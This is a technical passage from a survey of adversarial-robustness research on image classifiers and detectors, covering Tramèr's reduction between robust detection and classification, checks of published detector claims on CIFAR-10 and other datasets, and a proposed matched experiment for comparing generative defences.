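d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

Within that distance, f either rejects an input or labels it correctly. Since f accepted x′, its label for x′ must be y. The classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the detector is robust at ε. Its clean accuracy is at least as high as the detector's, since it returns f's label whenever f accepts the input.

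A made-up example with one pixel value shows why the budget has to be halved. Suppose the clean value is 100 and ε is 8. The detector accepts values from 98 to 102 as "cat", rejects those from 103 to 108, and accepts 109 and above as "dog". If the attacker changes the value to 104, the search covers 100 to 108, and every accepted value in that range is labelled "cat". The search might return "dog" if the attacker could change the value to 105, because it would then cover 101 to 109.

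Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can cope with noise. A simple code sends 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. A receiver who gets 011 can tell that an error occurred, and the same is true whenever one or two bits flip. The receiver can also correct the message by choosing the nearest valid word, 111, but this works only if a single bit flipped. In general, a code that detects α errors can correct α/2. Clean images correspond to the valid words, the attacker's change corresponds to the noise, and searching for an accepted input corresponds to choosing the nearest valid word.

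The reduction also extends known limits on classifiers to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that, for certain artificial tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy. If every sufficiently accurate classifier fails on at least a share β of images at distance ε, then every equally accurate detector fails on at least a share β at distance 2ε. (Tramèr's paper gives the detector's distance as ε/2, but his theorem supports only 2ε.) The same reasoning applies to proofs that robust classification needs more training data, because the construction turns a detector into a classifier without further training.

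### From a classifier to a detector

The converse builds a detector that is robust at ε from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector computes the classifier's label for x̂, then searches for any input within ε/2 of x̂ that gets a different label. If it finds one, it rejects x̂. Otherwise, it returns the label.

To fool this detector, the attacker needs an x̂ within ε of x such that every point within ε/2 of x̂ gets the same wrong label. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so if the classifier is robust within ε/2 of x, it labels the midpoint correctly and the attack fails. Tramèr states the result for any metric, but the proof requires such a midpoint to exist. One always exists for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms if pixel values are continuous. If pixel values can change only in whole brightness steps, the argument can fail when ε is an odd number of steps in the ℓ∞ norm.

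Unlike the original reduction, the converse lowers clean accuracy. The detector rejects every clean image that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly, so its clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the top CIFAR-10 entry in April 2026 had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. A detector built from it would be robust at 16/255 on up to 73.71% of images, but would reject at least 20% of the clean images that the classifier labels correctly.

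Tramèr points out that certified classifiers offer a fast approximation to the search. A certified classifier comes with a procedure that tries to prove that the label is constant throughout a neighbourhood of the input, and the detector can reject the input whenever the proof fails. The proof may also fail for safe inputs, so this detector rejects more clean images than the exact construction would.

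### Comparing claims made at different budgets

One can check a published detector by comparing its robust accuracy with detection at ε to the best classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2, on the same dataset and in the same norm. Claims at 26/255 and 8/255 then each have a reference value, even though no experiment tested both detectors at the same budget. Tramèr did this for 14 detectors on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Where a paper did not report robust accuracy with detection, he used the lower bound calculated from the detector's clean accuracy, false positives and missed attacks.

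His CIFAR-10 results cover deep Bayes, GAT, the Mahalanobis detector, a noise-based detector by Roth and colleagues (2019), and detectors by Feinman and colleagues (2017), Miller and colleagues (2019), Ma and Liu (2019), and Raghuram and colleagues (2021).

| Detector | Norm | Detection budget ε | Implied robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | ℓ2 | 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
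| Feinman and colleagues | ℓ2 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | ℓ2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | ℓ2 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Mahalanobis | ℓ∞ | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Deep Bayes | ℓ∞ | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

If the deep Bayes results held against every attack, they would imply a classifier with at least 80% robust accuracy at 13/255, where the best known classifier reached 44%. The GAT results would imply at least 90% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.85, where the best known classifier reached 66%. Adaptive attacks had already broken both defences before Tramèr made this comparison, so here the comparison explains in hindsight why the original claims deserved more suspicion.

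Tramèr does not specify which version of deep Bayes the 80% refers to. It is presumably the ten-class version with VGG16 features, because the published rates for the pixel models on CIFAR-binary are far from 80%. Even for the ten-class version, the figure cannot hold for the logit rule. That rule left about 31% of images mislabelled and accepted at the much smaller budget of 0.01, so its robust accuracy with detection is at most about 69%. KL detection is compatible with 80%, but it does not use the likelihood.

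The survey does not cover the PixelCNN detector, but the same arithmetic applies. In Uesato and colleagues' reproduction, the detector refused 1% of clean images and caught 99.7% of attacks at 8/255 that did not take it into account. With a 92% accurate classifier, like the one Song and colleagues protected, the bound would imply a classifier with 100% − (8% + 1% + 0.3%) = 90.7% robust accuracy at 4/255, well above the 79% achieved at the time. Suspicion would have been justified, since an attack that took the PixelCNN into account reduced its detection rate to zero.

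Across all three datasets, Tramèr found that 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers "far beyond the state-of-the-art", but the size of the gap varies a lot. An ImageNet detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) implied a robust accuracy of at least 76%, where the best classifier had 30%, while one by Yu and colleagues (2019) implied at least 7%, against 5%. A gap as small as the second is weak grounds for suspicion, especially since the classifier figures come from attacks and have errors too.

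One of the claims on MNIST can be refuted without the reduction. Raghuram and colleagues reported adaptive tests at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can often turn a 4 into a genuine picture of a 9, which a detector must accept if it accepts clean pictures of 9s.

The classifier results in the comparison date from 2022 or earlier, and classifiers have improved since. On RobustBench, the best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 without extra photographs rose from 64.58% for a 2021 model to 73.71%. Classification at 8/255 corresponds to detection at 16/255, so a claim that a new detector achieves much more than 74% at 16/255 would imply a breakthrough in classification. RobustBench's ℓ∞ table has no results at 13/255, the value needed for deep Bayes. But a larger budget cannot raise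 a classifier's robust accuracy, so none of the listed classifiers can exceed 73.71% at 13/255, and the implied 80% would still be a record.

A similar update is harder for GAT because recent work on ℓ2 robustness, such as *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, tests classifiers at a budget of 128/255, or about 0.50. Robust accuracy at this budget is only an upper bound on the same classifier's robust accuracy at 0.85, so it cannot replace the 66% figure.

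### Certified detection and certified classification

Certified defences can be compared without relying on the strength of an attack, because every success comes with a proof. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues (2020) with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), both on CIFAR-10. The classifier had 39% certified robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and the detector had 37% with detection at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the classifier had 33% at 8/255 and the detector had 32% at 16/255.

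Tramèr takes the close match as support for his view that, with current techniques, detectors can handle about twice the perturbation budget that classifiers can, and little more. The detector also runs efficiently, unlike the one that the converse builds from Zhang's classifier.

Two pairs of results from one classifier and one detector are limited evidence, though. The reduction concerns what is possible for the two tasks, so it does not imply that two particular training methods will perform equally well. The models were also weak by the standards of uncertified defences. RobustBench lists a version of Zhang's classifier with only 44.73% clean accuracy and 32.24% provable robust accuracy at 8/255. Tramèr adds that the reduction is less informative for certified defences, because extra computation clearly helps there. Given enough time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking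 every point within the perturbation budget.

### Whether extra computation could explain the gap

The constructed classifier is far too slow to run. At 4/255, each value in an 8-bit image can take up to nine levels, so an exhaustive search around a CIFAR-10 image would cover up to 9³⁰⁷², or about 10²⁹³¹, candidates. A gradient-based search would be faster, but it might miss an input that the detector accepts. A detector could therefore be as good as its developers claim without making any practical classifier better, and an implausible result in the comparison does not refute the claim.

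Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to use extra computation to improve robustness on these tasks. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for an artificial task, more robust classification requires more data regardless of computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so computing power does not seem to be what limits it. The constructed classifier also uses its extra computation only after training, which should make it weaker than a classifier trained with unlimited computation.

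Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, constructed a task for which a highly robust classifier exists but is computationally hard to learn, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Tramèr acknowledges that his reduction does not extend this hardness result to detectors, since a robust detector would imply only an inefficient classifier. Efficient robust detection might therefore be possible for such a task even though efficient robust classification is not. He considers these tasks unnatural and argues that human vision shows that ordinary images can be classified efficiently and robustly.

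*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) compares a defence that publishes a fixed model with one that, like the constructed classifier, does additional computation after it sees the input. Under cryptographic assumptions, it constructs tasks where the second kind of defence withstands attackers that defeat every defence of the first kind with the same training budget. This counts against assuming that computation at that stage can never help. But the result concerns generative tasks, in which an input may have many valid answers, and it allows the attacker to send any input, not just a slightly altered image. It therefore does not make it much more likely that an inefficient CIFAR-10 classifier with 80% robust accuracy at 13/255 exists.

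*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) explores defences for which adversarial examples exist but are computationally infeasible for an attacker to find. A detector of this kind would be safe in practice but would not meet the reduction's condition, which counts every accepted wrong label within the budget. The exhaustive search could find one of these errors and return the wrong label. A detector could therefore survive all known attacks without implying a robust classifier.

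The search is needed only because the measure lets a detector reject slightly altered images without penalty. Under the step loss that Chen, Raghuram and colleagues proposed, with α₀ set to 0.5, rejecting an image altered by up to half the budget counts as an error. A detector that does well under this loss already labels most of those images correctly, so it is a fast classifier robust at ε/2.

### Fixed attacks and other kinds of change

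Most of the papers in Tramèr's survey tested only a fixed set of attacks. He criticises them for concluding from such tests that a detector is robust against all attacks, and he evaluates that conclusion in his comparison. A paper may therefore report its detection rate correctly and still appear in the table with an implausible claim. The comparison casts doubt on generalising from the attacks tested to every permitted change. Some developers did run adaptive attacks, and in their case a large gap suggests that those attacks were too weak.

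The argument also requires a true metric, and the area of an adversarial patch is not one. A patch is a block of pixels that the attacker may change completely, and researchers usually measure it by its area. Suppose an attacker changes a 5-by-5 block of pixels in one corner of a CIFAR-10 image, and then another in the opposite corner. Each change has size 25, but a single square patch covering both must fill the whole image, with an area of 1,024. The triangle inequality would allow at most 50, so the proof does not work for patches. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for them.

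### What passing the check means

A detector that stays below the classifier baseline may still be weak. Of the eight CIFAR-10 detectors in the table, only that of Roth and colleagues stayed below it, at 66% against 79%. Yet Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues had reduced this noise-based detector's detection rate to 0% at the same budget.

Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) used the check on their own defence, TLDR, in *Two Heads are Better than One*. TLDR retrains a classifier on the unlabelled test inputs before labelling them (transduction). It then refuses an input if PGD finds a nearby input that gets a different label. This is similar to Tramèr's converse, but with a fast search instead of an exhaustive one. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, refusal raised robust accuracy under adaptive attacks from 51.6% to 73.9%. Palumbo and colleagues note that this is below the ceiling of 79% and take it as evidence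 that their evaluation is reliable.

That evidence is weak because the ceiling is loose for TLDR's model. The 79% comes from the best available classifier, whereas TLDR used a ResNet-20, a small network that reached only 44.8% at 8/255 with ordinary adversarial training. A network of the same size tested at 4/255 would be a closer baseline. Tramèr's theorem also assumes a fixed detector, but TLDR's model changes with the inputs it receives.

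In the same paper, Palumbo and colleagues report two robust accuracy figures for adversarial training with refusal but without transduction: 63.4% in their main comparison and 45.8% in a separate comparison of attack losses. Both figures come from PGD with the same loss on CIFAR-10. Both are below the 79% ceiling, so the check does not help decide which is closer to the truth.

For the same reason, it cannot rank a generative classifier against a separate detector when both have plausible results. If one scored at least 60% at 8/255 and the other at least 65%, both would pass, but the first could still be the better defence because these are lower bounds. The size of a gap cannot rank implausible claims either. Deep Bayes exceeds its baseline by 36 percentage points and GAT exceeds its own by 24, but this difference reflects how each paper tested its defence as much as how well the defence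 works.

### Repairing an image as an approximate search

PixelDefend's repair step closely resembles the constructed classifier, although neither Tramèr nor Song and colleagues draw the connection. Suppose a detector accepts an image when its likelihood p(x) is at least τ. One can look for an accepted image near x̂ by finding the most likely image within the search radius. If that image's likelihood is below τ, there is no accepted image within the radius. PixelDefend approximates this search and passes the result to the classifier. The variant that repairs only suspicious-looking images is even closer to the constructed classifier, which also leaves accepted inputs unchanged.

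For the proof to apply to this repair, the search radius r must be at least the attacker's budget a, so that the search can reach the clean image. The search may return an image up to a + r from the clean one, so the detector must be robust at that distance. The least demanding choice, r = a, gives the factor of two in Tramèr's theorem. PixelDefend's experiments on CIFAR-10 used an attack budget of 8/255 and a search radius of 16/255, so the guarantee would require a detector that is robust at 24/255.

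The PixelCNN detector was not robust even at 8/255, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the repair, though the repair could still work. The theorem requires every accepted image in range to have the right label, whereas the repair searches for the most likely image, which might have the right label more often than the others. The attack by Uesato and colleagues reduced accuracy to about 10% with a similar repair step.

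Defences of this kind are also missing from the baseline. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2021) admits only deterministic defences without an optimisation loop, because defences that break these rules often just make gradient-based attacks harder. The rules would exclude both the constructed classifier and RDC, the diffusion classifier that raises an image's likelihood before labelling it. RDC's reported robust accuracy of 75.67% at 8/255 is slightly above the leaderboard's best, but it is an upper estimate. If such a classifier had a clear lead under stronger attacks, extra computation after training would have improved robustness on real photographs, and Tramèr's main reason for doubting the detectors' claims would be somewhat weaker.

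## What existing comparisons hold fixed

A fair comparison of two defences needs the same network, equal clean accuracy, equal false-positive rates, the same perturbation budget and equally informed attackers. Three studies each equalise some of these conditions: the CIFAR-10 experiment of Li and colleagues; *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which compares rejection scores; and *Learning to Verify*. None of the three compares a deep generative classifier that rejects inputs by its own likelihood with a separately trained generative model of images, so they do not compare the two families directly.

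| | Li and colleagues | Pang and colleagues | *Learning to Verify* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying network | One VGG16, with features from two layers | Mainly ResNet-18, trained in several ways | The same trained ResNet-18 for every detector |
| Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 88.33% to 93.49% | Varies with the training method | 92.98% for every detector |
| False alarms | 5% of training images | At most 5% of correctly labelled inputs | About 5% of clean images |
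| Main ℓ∞ budget | 0.01 to 0.2 | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| Attacker | Ignores the detector | Ignores the rejector in the main tests | Attacks each detector through its own score |
| Generative models tested | VAEs on VGG16 features | Simple densities of the classifier's features | A Gaussian-based distance on the classifier's features |

### Two kinds of classifier on one set of features

Li and colleagues trained small classifiers, or heads, on features from a single VGG16 network. The GBZ and GBY heads are generative. The DBX head is discriminative, because it computes a hidden code from the features and predicts the label from that code, without modelling the features. The heads used the same encoder architecture and faced attacks with the same settings.

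With features from VGG16's ninth convolutional layer and ε = 0.01, the generative head, GBZ, had 61.1% accuracy under PGD, and the discriminative head, DBX, had 24.0%. With features from a later, fully connected layer, the figures were 37.7% and 23.4%, so the generative head's lead shrank from 37 points to 14. The size of the generative advantage therefore depends on where the heads attach, even when they share a network.

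Only KL detection applies to every model in the experiment. The table shows the estimated share of images that were both mislabelled and accepted under the PGD attack, calculated from the published accuracies and detection rates. GBZ and DBX use the convolutional features.

| ε | VGG16, KL rule | DBX, KL rule | GBZ, KL rule | GBZ, logit rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 7% | 4% | 31% |
| 0.02 | 8% | 7% | 4% | 24% |
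| 0.05 | 33% | 1% | 2% | 2% |

At the smallest budget, the choice of detection rule mattered far more than the head. An ordinary VGG16 with KL detection let through about 5% of the attacked images, while GBZ with a likelihood rule let through about 31%. These results do not show that KL detection is the better defence, because the attacks were not designed to evade it, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated it on the same kind of features.

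### Rejection scores on adversarially trained networks

Pang and colleagues used classifiers that already had some robustness from adversarial training. They set each threshold to refuse at most 5% of the inputs that the classifier labelled correctly, then reported accuracy among accepted inputs. This measure can hide many undetected errors. One ResNet-18 had 53.58% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, and refusing low-confidence inputs raised accuracy among accepted inputs to 57.23%. If the rule refused exactly 5% of the correctly labelled attacked images, the system accepted and correctly labelled 50.9% of all attacked images, and accepted and mislabelled 38.0%. Without rejection, it would have mislabelled 46.4%, so the rule stopped fewer than one error in five.

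The next table compares several scores on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at 8/255, under 100 steps of PGD with ten restarts. The AUC measures how well each score separates correctly labelled inputs from mislabelled ones.

| Score | Source of the score | Accuracy among accepted inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Similarity to stored features of training images | 53.12% | 0.588 |
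| Gaussian discriminant analysis | One Gaussian per class, fitted to the features | 53.88% | 0.589 |
| Gaussian mixture | Mixture of Gaussians, fitted to the features | 54.35% | 0.607 |
| Energy | The classifier's logits, read as an unnormalised density | 57.04% | 0.763 |
| Confidence | The highest class probability | 57.30% | 0.768 |
| Rectified confidence | Confidence multiplied by a learned correction | 58.21% | 0.776 |

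The first three scores come from simple generative models that Pang and colleagues fitted after training the classifier. These scores resemble generative-model detection, but they are computed only from the classifier's features, so they cannot reflect changes that those features discard. The energy score is closer to likelihood rejection because it is computed from the same logits as the predicted label.

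Energy did better than the three fitted densities, but the comparison was uneven. The energy method trained the network to give correctly and wrongly labelled inputs different scores, while the densities had no such training. Using the same style of network for every method also put the densities at a disadvantage, because researchers had designed these scores for normally trained classifiers, and adversarial training makes the features of each class more irregular. The Gaussian method had an AUC of 0.461 when all classes shared a covariance matrix and 0.589 when each class had its own.

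These attacks targeted only the classifier. Pang and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks with five different objectives, but all five included a term for their own rejector. In a separate test, they searched for the smallest change that both fooled the classifier and raised the rejector's score above its median on the training set. A threshold at the median would reject about half the training images, so these results do not apply to a system with a 5% false-alarm rate.

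Two of the baselines also ranked differently in that test depending on the norm. The average ℓ∞ change needed was 37.54/255 for the energy detector and 30.48/255 for SelectiveNet, a network trained to choose which inputs to accept. Under the ℓ2 attack, the average squared length of the change was 2.42 for the energy detector and 2.70 for SelectiveNet.

### Equal knowledge but unequal training

*Learning to Verify* tests every detector against an attacker that knows how the detector works. One fixed classifier labels each image, and the defence rejects the image if a second network, the verifier, gives that label too low a probability. In the main comparison, PGD attacked the classifier and each detector together, using that detector's own score. The table shows the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that each detector accepted, averaged over three training runs.

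| Detector | Type | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Second discriminative network, trained against attacks | 57.23% |
| Activation detector | Logistic regression on internal activations | 98.00% |
| Energy | Calculated from the classifier's logits | 99.27% |
| Softmax confidence | The classifier's highest probability | 99.37% |
| Diagonal Mahalanobis | Distance from typical features, with a separate variance for each feature | 100.00% |

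The classifier, budget and attacker's knowledge were the same, but only the verifier had trained on attacks designed to fool it. This difference explains most of its lead. In one ablation, removing that training raised the share of accepted attacks from 53.80% to 99.80%, about the same as for the baselines. The comparison is good evidence for training a detector against attacks, but it does not show which kind of score works best when training is equal.

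The attack also targeted one assigned wrong class per image. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try all nine and keep the best result, so 57.23% probably understates the verifier's weakness. The verifier did much worse under a Carlini-Wagner-style attack with an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, accepting 95.63% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10. That budget is far outside the verifier's training conditions, since a change of 8/255 per pixel value has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. The baselines have no matching ℓ2 results.

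False-alarm rates are also comparable only if they refer to the same unit of decision, such as a single image or a batch. The batch detector of Zhou and colleagues controls the probability of wrongly flagging a clean batch. They report almost perfect detection with batches of ten at 4/255. An ordinary detector that independently refuses 5% of clean images would refuse at least one image in about 40% of clean batches of ten (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). A batch detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag only 5% of clean batches, but each alarm would apply to all ten images.

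### Why a lower result may only mean a better attack

Even with all these conditions equal, the attack may work better on one defence than on the other. Let R be a defence's true robust accuracy with detection, and let m be the share of images for which a successful change exists but the attack fails to find it. The experiment measures

R̂ = R + m

Since m cannot be negative, R̂ is an upper bound on R, apart from sampling error. For two defences, the measured difference is

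R̂₁ − R̂₂ = (R₁ − R₂) + (m₁ − m₂)

If the first defence scores 60% and the second 45%, the first may be more robust, or the attack may have missed more of the first defence's weaknesses. Both scores are upper bounds on robustness, and a stronger attack could lower them by different amounts.

This happened in the deep Bayes experiment. Besides PGD, Li and colleagues used the momentum iterative method (MIM), which bases each step on the current gradient combined with earlier ones. Both attacks took 40 steps of size 0.01. The table gives the accuracy of the two generative heads on convolutional features, before any rejection.

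| ε | Attack | GBZ | GBY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | PGD | 61.1% | 66.5% |
| 0.01 | MIM | 57.6% | 39.1% |
| 0.02 | PGD | 38.3% | 26.6% |
| 0.02 | MIM | 43.5% | 18.1% |

At ε = 0.01, GBY looks about five points better than GBZ under PGD and about eighteen points worse under MIM. At ε = 0.02, PGD is the stronger attack on GBZ and MIM is stronger on GBY, so testing with only one attack would favour one of the models.

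Taking each model's lower average is better, but it does not give the worst result for each image. At ε = 0.01, PGD fooled GBZ on 38.9% of images and MIM on 42.4%. The share of images that survived both attacks could be anywhere from 18.7%, if the attacks succeeded on different images, to 57.6%, if their successes overlapped as much as possible. The same calculation for GBY gives 5.6% to 39.1%. These ranges overlap, so the published averages do not show which model was more robust, even to these two attacks.

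Changing the attack also reversed a ranking in Pang and colleagues' results. Under PGD with 100 steps and ten restarts, a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, scored 57.62% with confidence-based rejection, slightly above the energy detector's 57.04%. Under an attack that tried each wrong class separately, the TRADES network scored 53.69% and the energy detector 55.40%. CCAT fell much further, from 51.68% to 34.21%. The budget was 8/255 throughout.

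### Equal effort is not equal strength

Testing both defences on the same adversarial images would not make the comparison fair, because an image made to fool one model may not fool another. Li and colleagues took successful PGD attacks on one MNIST model, with perturbations of up to 0.3, and tried them on others. The generative classifier GFZ correctly labelled 66.5% of the images made against DFX, a discriminative model, and DFX correctly labelled 53.7% of the images made against GFZ. Each model mislabelled every image made against it, because the sets contained only successful attacks, so the choice of set would determine which model did better.

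Running the same attack code separately on each defence avoids this problem, but the code may work better against one defence than the other. SPSA was much weaker than PGD against GBZ on MNIST, but it got past PixelDefend's repair step, which hampers gradient-based attacks such as PGD. A comparison would therefore overstate the robustness of PixelDefend if it used only PGD, or of GBZ if it used only SPSA.

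Equal computing time does not fix this, because extra computation helps only if the attack uses it well. In the deep Bayes tests, SPSA ran for 100 iterations with 2,000 samples per gradient estimate, or 200,000 samples per image. PGD used only 40 gradient steps and still did more damage.

Giving every attack the same computing limit also favours slow defences. With 20,000 forward passes per image, a noise-averaging attack on EPS-AD could take only 100 steps on CIFAR-10, while an attack on a detector that needs one pass could take 20,000. Giving both attacks the same number of steps would allow more computation against EPS-AD, but the attacker's gradients would still be noisy. The limit should reflect how much computation a real attacker could use against each system.

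### A matched experiment

A better experiment would use the same generative model G in both families of defence. G provides both a label and a likelihood p(x), and a conventional classifier C with the same clean accuracy provides the alternative labels. The experiment would then test these systems:

| System | Source of the label | Source of the refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood rejection | G | p(x) under G |
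| Generative-model detection | C | p(x) under G |
| Separate copy | G | p(x) under G′, a second training run of the same design |
| Controls without refusal | G or C | None |

With a common threshold τ, likelihood rejection and generative-model detection reject the same inputs, whether clean or attacked. Their false-positive rates are therefore equal at every threshold, and any difference in their true robustness must come from the labels they assign. Replacing G with G′ as the detector would test Li and colleagues' claim that a classifier and detector benefit from sharing one representation.

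A normalizing flow would be a good first choice for G, because attackers could use its exact likelihood and gradients directly. However, the result might not extend to diffusion classifiers, which are much more accurate on photographs.

Matching C's clean accuracy to G's takes some care. The best flow that Fetaya and colleagues trained reached 84% on CIFAR-10, well below a good conventional network. Experimenters could weaken C by shrinking it or stopping its training early, but either change might also affect its robustness. Even if both classifiers were 84% accurate, they might make mistakes on different images, with only one of them right on as many as 32% of the images. Training C to reproduce G's labels would probably reduce this mismatch. The experiment should also include C at full accuracy, since a developer would have no reason to deploy a weakened version.

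One search per image could provide the full rejection curve. For a system that gives label F(x), the attacker looks for the mislabelled version with the highest likelihood:

s(x) = max log p(x′), over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε and F(x′) ≠ y

If F labels the clean image correctly, the system is robust on that image exactly when

s(x) < τ ≤ log p(x)

The right-hand condition ensures that the system accepts the clean image, and the left-hand condition ensures that it rejects every mislabelled version. Suppose the clean image has a log-likelihood of −7,400 and its most likely mislabelled version has −7,900. Any threshold above −7,900 and up to −7,400 protects the image. But if the attacker can find a mislabelled version with a log-likelihood of −7,300, no threshold works. Uesato and colleagues found such cases when they attacked the PixelCNN detector. Counting the protected images at each threshold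 τ gives robust accuracy with detection at every false-positive rate.

The attacker cannot compute s(x) exactly, so the experiment should use several adaptive attacks, such as joint and orthogonal gradient attacks, feature matching, SPSA and the boundary attack, and keep the highest value found for each image. The experimenters should also test every altered image made for one system on the other. Because the systems share a detector, an image that passes it in one will also pass in the other, so only the label needs checking. They should keep adding steps and restarts until the results stop falling, and report the computation used.

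Testing both systems on the same images also reduces sampling error. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, likelihood rejection protects 80 that generative-model detection fails to protect, and the reverse is true for 40. The difference is four percentage points, with a margin of error of about two points. With two separate samples of 1,000, the margin would be about four points when both accuracies are near 50%, so the same difference would be barely distinguishable from chance.

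Certified lower bounds would help where available. If a proof guarantees at least 55% for one system and an attack shows that the other cannot exceed 50%, the first is more robust under that threat model. If only the guarantees were compared, the ranking would also depend on the proof methods. A certificate from randomized smoothing covers only the smoothed system, so the attacks would have to target the smoothed system too.

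Each control removes a different source of unfairness and leaves another:

| Control | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| One generative model for both systems | Differences in the detector's quality and false-positive rate | The result may apply only to that type of model |
| Equal clean accuracy | An advantage from fewer ordinary errors | Different errors, and side effects of weakening C |
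| The full rejection curve | A threshold that happens to favour one system | Disagreement over the cost of refusing an input |
| The worst result per image over several attacks | Dependence on one attack that suits one system | Successful changes that every attack missed |
| Certified lower bounds | Dependence on attack strength for the proven share | The gap between the guarantee and the best attack |

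The hardest difference to remove is how easily attackers can change the two kinds of label. Inputs are equally hard to get accepted in both systems, but an attacker may find wrong labels more easily with C's gradients than with G's. Suppose the lowest results found were 5% for generative-model detection and 60% for likelihood rejection. The 5% would be strong evidence that generative-model detection is weak, but the 60% would be provisional, because a better attack on G's labels could still lower it.
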